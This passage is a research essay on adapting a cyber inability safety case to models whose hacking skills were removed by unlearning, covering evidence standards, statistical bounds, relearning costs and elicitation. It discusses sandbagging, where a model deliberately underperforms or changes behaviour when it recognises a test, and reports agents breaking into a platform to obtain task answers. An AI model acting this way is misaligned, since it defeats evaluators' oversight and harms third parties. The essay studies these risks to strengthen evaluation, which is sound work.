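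Controlling data looks promising because the models needed data from a virus family to perform well on it and learned little about it from other families. If a dangerous set of sequences stayed private, a model trained on everything else would probably remain fairly poor at predicting them, and an attacker could not fine-tune on those sequences. Most of the relevant sequences are already public, so such controls would mainly protect data that laboratories have not yet produced.

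## A cyber inability safety case adapted to an unlearned model

After a developer has used unlearning to remove hacking skills from a model and its test scores have fallen, the developer still has to turn those scores into an argument that outsiders can check. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how to argue that a model lacks the abilities that would make it an unacceptable cyber risk, even with no safeguards in place. It covers cybersecurity because people understand the near-term risks there fairly well, and it uses an inability argument because that is the simplest kind. The template was written for ordinary models, and several steps of its argument stop working once a developer has deliberately lowered a model's scores.

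### The claim tree

The template is a tree of claims. The top claim is too broad to test, so each argument below it either divides a claim into narrower ones or replaces it with a similar, testable claim. At the bottom, evidence supports the claims directly. Goemans and colleagues also list the assumptions behind each step and the "defeaters", which are specific reasons why the evidence might not support a claim.

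The developer's top-level claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk in a stated deployment. The template leaves others to decide how much risk is acceptable. It also does not quantify the risk, because Goemans and colleagues think nobody can yet reliably check a model against a numerical risk limit.

The next step divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use techniques people already understand, and novel ones. Nobody can list novel attacks in advance, so the developer promises to watch for them after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency.

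For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models and specifies an attacker, a method and a target for each. In the example that runs through the template, a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, uses the AI model to find and exploit software vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. Goemans and colleagues rank attackers in seven tiers, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced state. They count the AI model as providing uplift if it raises an attacker to a higher tier. So the model must not enable the data analyst to perform like a cybersecurity apprentice, who has one to three years of professional experience.

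The proxy tasks for this risk model are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one on finding vulnerabilities and one on exploiting them. In these challenges, the model must obtain a string of text hidden in a computer system, which makes grading easy. The pass mark depends on how well people at each tier do on the challenges using only internet search. The developer also needs experiments or expert opinion to show that the challenges predict success in real attacks.

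The developer then decides how to run the tests. People can attempt the tasks with the model's help, or the model can work as an agent, either alone or with hints from a tester. Goemans and colleagues want tests of agents as well as people, because an attacker with some technical skill could do better by building an agent than by chatting with the model.

Finally, the developer reports scores below the pass mark and argues that the testers didn't miss a capability. They might have missed one because they didn't try hard enough or because the model deliberately did badly (sandbagging).

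### What changes for an unlearned model

Goemans and colleagues let the developer concentrate on the easiest risk models, reasoning that a model that can't help with a basic attack is unlikely to help with an advanced one. This is sensible for a model trained in the ordinary way, but it can fail after unlearning. If the developer chose mostly beginners' hacking guides as the material to unlearn, the model might lose the tricks that beginners use but still be able to analyse unfamiliar software, which is harder and more dangerous. The safety case for an unlearned model therefore has to cover difficult attacks too.

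The proxy tasks also need a stricter standard. In the template, a proxy task is adequate if it resembles the real activity or predicts success in it. But unlearning can make a model fail a proxy task while leaving it able to do the real activity, so each proxy task should be a step the attack requires. An attacker who plans to break in through an unknown flaw must find the flaw and then write a program that exploits it, so a model that can do neither is little help. The same model might still help an attacker who tricks an employee into giving away a password, so that attack needs its own risk model and proxy tasks.

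The developer of an unlearned model would then have to defend five claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The risk models cover the important threats | A list of attackers, methods and targets that outside security experts have reviewed, with tests of hard attacks as well as easy ones | An attack that nobody listed, perhaps because governments keep it secret |
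| The proxy tasks are necessary steps and played no part in the unlearning | Experts' reasons why the attack needs each step; good scores from the original model; records showing that the engineers never saw the tasks | A route that avoids the step, or a leak of the tasks |
| Elicitation matches the attacker's means | Tests with the tools, number of attempts and training the attacker could afford; the original model reaching its known level under the same conditions | Private data or agent software better than the testers' |
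| Unlearning removed the capability and didn't just hide it | Fine-tuning on unrelated material and on part of the removed material, with the original and, if possible, a filtered model for comparison | A return of the capability with too little training to have taught it |
| The result survives what users can do to the model | Repeated tests with tools, web search, fine-tuning and compression, separately and together | A combination that nobody tried |

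The claims about hidden capability and about surviving users' changes overlap because fine-tuning is relevant to both. They are still worth separating, because a capability left in the weights may come back through an attack the testers never thought of, even if none of the attacks they tried restored it.

The gpt-oss test showed that refusals can hide a capability, and OpenAI's cyber models are a more recent example. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026), GPT-5.6 with its usual guardrails completed 1.5% of a set of sensitive cybersecurity requests, while a version OpenAI had trained for security work completed 95%. Some of the difference may come from that extra training, but OpenAI had classed the underlying model itself as High for cybersecurity.

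Some unlearning methods also produce refusals. *AGT^AO* (2026) tests its method on the cybersecurity part of WMDP and includes a sample answer in which the unlearned model politely explains that it can't discuss the subject. Other methods gave gibberish or revealed the dangerous fact, so a fluent refusal is an improvement for users. But it is no better evidence that the model has lost the knowledge than a refusal from a model that never underwent unlearning.

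The argument works only if all five claims are true, so small doubts add up. If a reviewer were 90% confident in each claim, and the doubts were independent, the reviewer should be only about 59% confident in all five (0.9⁵). Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false and suggest that later work should attach probabilities. Doing so seems urgent for an unlearned model, because reasonable experts would doubt several of the claims.

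### An example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented, except the attackers' budgets, which come from the template. A company sells a model for programming and wants to show that a technical non-expert with $1,000 could not use it to exploit vulnerabilities in infrastructure. Outside testers draw 59 exploitation tasks at random from a large private collection. Apprentices with only internet search solve 10% of such tasks, so the company uses that rate as its threshold. It also states in advance a margin of two percentage points, so it must show that the model's true success rate is at most 8%.

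The original model solves 24 of the 59 tasks and the unlearned model solves none. That doesn't prove that its success rate is zero, since a model that could solve one task in a hundred would probably fail all 59 as well. If p is the true success rate and the trials are independent, the probability of 59 failures in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 59 times. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability exactly 5%:

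(1 − p)^59 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/59) ≈ 0.05

The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model would solve no more than about 5% of such tasks, which is within its limit of 8%. With no successes on only 30 tasks, the bound would be about 9.5%, and the company would miss its limit because it had run too few tests. One success in 59 tasks would raise the bound to about 7.8%, just within the limit, and two would raise it to about 10.3%, which is over the limit.

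The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent. If the testers had made ten attempts at each of six tasks, the model might have failed all ten attempts at a task for the same reason. In the worst case, the 60 failures would count as only six independent trials, and the upper bound would be 39%.

The company must also test the model under every condition the attacker could create. Suppose the company runs the 59 tasks in five settings (ordinary prompts, agent tools, web search, compressed weights, and all of these together) and the model fails every time. To be 95% confident about all five settings at once, the company can use a 99% bound for each. That bound is about 7.5%, which still passes by half a point.

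An attacker may get more than one try. At a success rate of 5% per attempt, somebody who made 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that an attacker who made 50 attempts would have less than a 10% chance of success, the company would need to show that the success rate per attempt is below about 0.2%, which would take about 1,420 trials without a success. Real attempts on one target are not fully independent, so the calculation probably overstates the attacker's chances. But computers can run and grade capture-the-flag tasks automatically, so it is reasonable to ask a company that wants to make this claim to run 1,420 trials.

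### The relearning margin

The bound describes the model as tested, and someone who can retrain the model may be able to restore what it lost. A developer can express how hard this is for a particular attacker as a relearning margin:

relearning margin = cost of returning the model to the threshold ÷ attacker's budget

The cost should cover data, labour and computing. If the margin is below 1, the attacker can afford to restore the capability. A margin slightly above 1 offers little reassurance, because somebody else may find a cheaper method than the testers did. The company in the example decides beforehand to require a margin of at least 10. Its testers then fine-tune the unlearned model until it reaches the 10% threshold, and the cheapest method they find costs $30,000.

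Whether that is enough depends on how the company releases the model.

| | Interface without fine-tuning | Interface with fine-tuning | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders retrain the model? | No | Yes, on the company's servers | Yes, anywhere |
| Budget that matters | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1 million |
| Relearning margin | Not needed | 30 | 0.03 |
| Does the inability argument hold? | Yes, if the weights are secure | Yes, while the company controls the fine-tuning | No |

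The budget changes in the last column because, as with gpt-oss, someone richer could do the retraining once and publish the result for the non-expert to download. In the template, a moderately resourced state or a commercial hacking company has at least $1 million for an operation, so $30,000 would hardly matter to either. A margin of 10 against that budget would require relearning to cost $10 million.

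A rich customer could also pay to fine-tune the model through the company's interface and share access to it. But the company could inspect the training data and close the account.

The company should also compare the cost of relearning with the cost of using another model. If another developer's open-weight model already reaches the threshold and costs $200 to set up, few attackers would spend $30,000 restoring this one. This scenario is plausible. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports complaints from security researchers that limits on OpenAI's cyber models put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

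A cheap alternative would support the same kind of relative claim that OpenAI made for gpt-oss, but the inability argument would still fail. The comparison can also mislead if it covers only the cost of reaching the threshold. The $200 model might barely reach 10%, while another $5,000 of training might bring the unlearned model back to the original model's 41%. The company should therefore compare what each model can do at several levels of spending.

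### Can unlearning remove a skill?

It is far from certain that unlearning could remove a model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities while leaving a product that programmers would pay for, as the example assumed. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which is often fairly localised in a model, from capabilities, which come from combining many pieces of knowledge and are spread more widely through its parameters. They warn that a model might reconstruct security exploits from basic programming concepts even after a developer has removed everything explicitly about hacking.

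If a program reserves space for 256 characters but accepts 300, the extra characters overwrite whatever the computer stores next. The program may then crash, or an attacker may be able to take control of it. To notice and fix this mistake, a programmer needs to understand how the computer stores data and follow what the program does step by step. An attacker uses the same understanding. If unlearning removed it, the model would be worse at finding ordinary bugs, and perhaps at avoiding them in its own code. Barez and colleagues describe this as a blind spot, where a model that no longer understands a type of vulnerability may fail to recognise and avoid it in new situations.

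Published experiments on unlearning in cybersecurity mostly measure knowledge. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that its method greatly reduced a model's score on offensive cybersecurity questions, with little effect on general knowledge or related harmless abilities. This is promising, and better than RMU's result on computer security. But a low score on a question-and-answer test doesn't show whether the model could still break into a system if it had tools and could experiment.

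Even on a knowledge test, the average score can hide what a model has retained. *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (2025) breaks the ability to assist in cyberattacks into separate concepts, such as evading a target's defences, and estimates how much knowledge of each one remains after unlearning. Overall accuracy can fall as intended while the model retains some of the critical concepts, in which case unlearning would not hinder an attacker who needed help with only those. The paper also proposes a method for removing the remaining knowledge. If the developer uses it, however, the diagnostic test becomes one of the targets of the unlearning, and the developer needs another set of tasks for the safety case.

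The best evidence about skills comes from companies that have tried to limit the cyber abilities of commercial models. While training Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" its cyber capabilities. The model was notably better at software engineering than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, but according to Zvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the two were similar in cybersecurity. We would expect this if Anthropic had succeeded in separating hacking from programming. But Anthropic published neither the method nor its measured effect, and there is no public version of Opus 4.7 without the treatment, so outsiders can't tell whether the efforts made any difference. Anthropic also released the model with filters that block high-risk requests, and didn't claim that it was unable to help attackers.

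Anthropic avoided training Claude Opus 5 on cyber tasks. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the model still improved substantially at these tasks because it had become more capable in general. In Anthropic's tests of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, a stronger cyber model (Quartz, 2026). But Opus 5 produced working exploits in only 4 of the challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

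These results suggest that finding vulnerabilities follows from general programming ability, so unlearning could probably remove that skill only by making the model a worse programmer. Exploiting vulnerabilities seems to depend more on specialised practice and may be a more realistic target. Removing only the second skill would also suit defenders, who need to find flaws more often than to exploit them. The evidence is indirect, though, because leaving out cyber training is different from removing a skill the model already has, and the two models may differ in other ways that affect their scores. The next general improvement may also close the gap in exploitation.

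There are signs that this can happen quickly. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* gives scores on ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model, scored 32.1%. The general-purpose GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%, and its specialised relative GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%. Astra beat the older specialised model by about ten points and trailed the new one by only about six. OpenAI may have included some security training in Astra too, so its score may not be due to general ability alone. Still, a developer who removed exploitation skills from one model should expect to repeat the work on the next, and to find it harder.

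A proper experiment would give the original and unlearned models three sets of tasks: exploiting vulnerabilities, finding and repairing them, and ordinary programming. If unlearning lowered the exploitation score from 40% to 2% and the other two by one percentage point each (invented figures), it would have separated the skills. If it lowered all three substantially, it would mostly have made the model worse overall. The testers would then have to repeat the comparison with fine-tuning.

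Relearning is harder to interpret for skills than for facts. Deeb and Roger could retrain a model on some facts and test it on unrelated ones, knowing that the retraining hadn't taught the answers. But practice on one type of vulnerability may teach a model about another, so an improvement could mean either that the skill was hidden or that the model learned it again. Giving a filtered model the same practice would help distinguish these, but filtering out a skill that depends on general programming may be no easier than unlearning it.

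*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) cites several of these difficulties and concludes that developers should control who can use a capability instead of removing it. This is a strong alternative for cybersecurity. Anthropic and OpenAI already offer less restricted models to verified security professionals. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber helped find 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, valuable work that a model without these skills couldn't do. But access controls can't restrict the use of a model whose weights are public, so a reliable way to remove skills would be most useful for those models.

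### Threats that nobody listed

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that a safety case built on a list of threats is only as good as the list. They also say that new kinds of harm might emerge faster than the developer can respond, and that the developer would have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a model from sale.

Their list of attackers includes only people, from novices to states, and in 2024 they described AI systems that attack on their own as speculative. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform to look for the answers to a task they had been given. No human attacker intended this, so a risk model that starts with a person and a budget would not have included it. A developer who removes hacking skills partly to prevent such incidents needs a separate risk model in which the agent's computing allowance and access to tools replace the attacker's budget.

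Adding each new threat to the list after it appears is reasonable for a model on the developer's servers, provided the developer updates the case. This approach also works reasonably well for unlearned models, since the developer can switch customers to another version. Goemans and colleagues expect that a safety case for open weights would need more foresight.

### Weak elicitation and sandbagging

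Critics may also doubt that the testers tried as hard as an attacker would. Goemans and colleagues want testers to follow what other people achieve on public leaderboards, and to keep improving their prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further work brings little gain. Even so, some attackers keep their best techniques secret, and a state may have a private database of vulnerabilities to train on. The template therefore sets the pass mark low enough that moderately better elicitation wouldn't matter.

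Testers of an unlearned model have an extra way to check their elicitation methods, which is to apply them to the original model, whose abilities they already know. If the original also does badly, the elicitation is at fault. They could also test whether the methods recover the abilities hidden in a copy of the original that the developer has trained to refuse. Failure would be a good reason to distrust the results on the unlearned model, though success would not prove that the methods can uncover every kind of hidden capability.

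Sandbagging is harder to address. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that current models were very unlikely to be capable of it. The Insider reports that OpenAI still worries in late 2026 that a model might recognise a test and change its behaviour. The template suggests watching for scores that depart suddenly from the trend of earlier models in the same family, which could be a warning sign. Unlearning is supposed to push a model's scores far below that trend, so this check works only on the original model.

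The template guards against sandbagging mainly by fine-tuning the model on demonstrations of the task, but this can also reteach an unlearned model the removed skill. If the model then succeeds, the testers may not know whether it had been holding back or has just relearned. Under the threshold target, this hardly matters for open weights, because the success counts against the developer either way. It matters a great deal for a model served through an interface without fine-tuning, because customers can't retrain the model, but a model that had been holding back could use the skill at any time. Testers should therefore begin with very few demonstrations, or with unrelated ones, and treat a rapid recovery as a sign that the skill was there all along.

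### Is this really a safety case?

In March 2026, three researchers at the University of York argued in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers had adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. In older industries, engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and maintain the case until they retire the system. AI safety cases mostly appear at the end, after a developer has tested a finished model and found nothing wrong. The paper contrasts this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence.

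It also criticises the Goemans template for resting one claim, that the model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. The omission matters because the evidence, that the developer will monitor for novel attacks and respond to them, supports only the much weaker claim that the developer would notice an attack. The simplest repair is to make the weaker claim and state how much harm could happen before the developer reacts.

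The York researchers worry more about "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already wanted to do. A safety case for an unlearned model seems especially vulnerable to this, because the developer chooses what to remove, how to measure the removal and when to stop trying to undo it, and can keep adjusting all three until the results look favorable. Goemans and colleagues list a related defeater, which is that commercial pressure may tempt evaluators to pick tasks the model is bad at.

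Yet unlearning also fits the older method better than most AI safeguards do. Safety engineers try to eliminate a hazard before they try to reduce its risk, and removing a dangerous capability is about as close to elimination as an AI developer can get. The York paper mentions changes to training that limit dangerous capabilities as an example of what a fuller safety case should cover. A developer could record why it chose unlearning over filtering the data, which methods it tried and rejected, and every attack that brought the capability back. In a hazard log, a running list of dangers and the steps taken against them, the failed attempts would be as useful to a reviewer as the final score. The York researchers also want a named person or body to accept responsibility for the remaining risk, which with unlearning includes the risk from the original model.

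Outside review would help with the incentive problem. Goemans and colleagues ask for independent reviewers to see the elicitation report and the transcripts of individual test runs. Reviewers of an unlearned model would also need the original model, the material the developer used for unlearning, and permission to fine-tune both versions. They should also choose the withheld tasks. Anthropic reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 5 on simulated networks before its release, but checking whether unlearning can be reversed requires much deeper access than testing a finished product.

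A safety case for an unlearned model should also have an expiry date, because relearning gets cheaper as computing prices fall and people find better methods. If the cost of relearning halved every year (an invented rate), the $30,000 in the example would fall to $10,000 after about 19 months. That is 10 times the budget of an attacker with $1,000, the smallest margin the company accepts. The company should repeat the tests well before then, and sooner if somebody publishes a new way to recover removed skills, if agent software improves sharply, or if the company changes the model or starts offering fine-tuning.

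When the case expires for a model on the company's servers, the company renews the case, adds safeguards or withdraws the model. Before releasing open weights, the company would need to show that relearning will remain infeasible for as long as anyone might want to use the model. At the rate in the example, even a margin of 1,000 would be gone in ten years.
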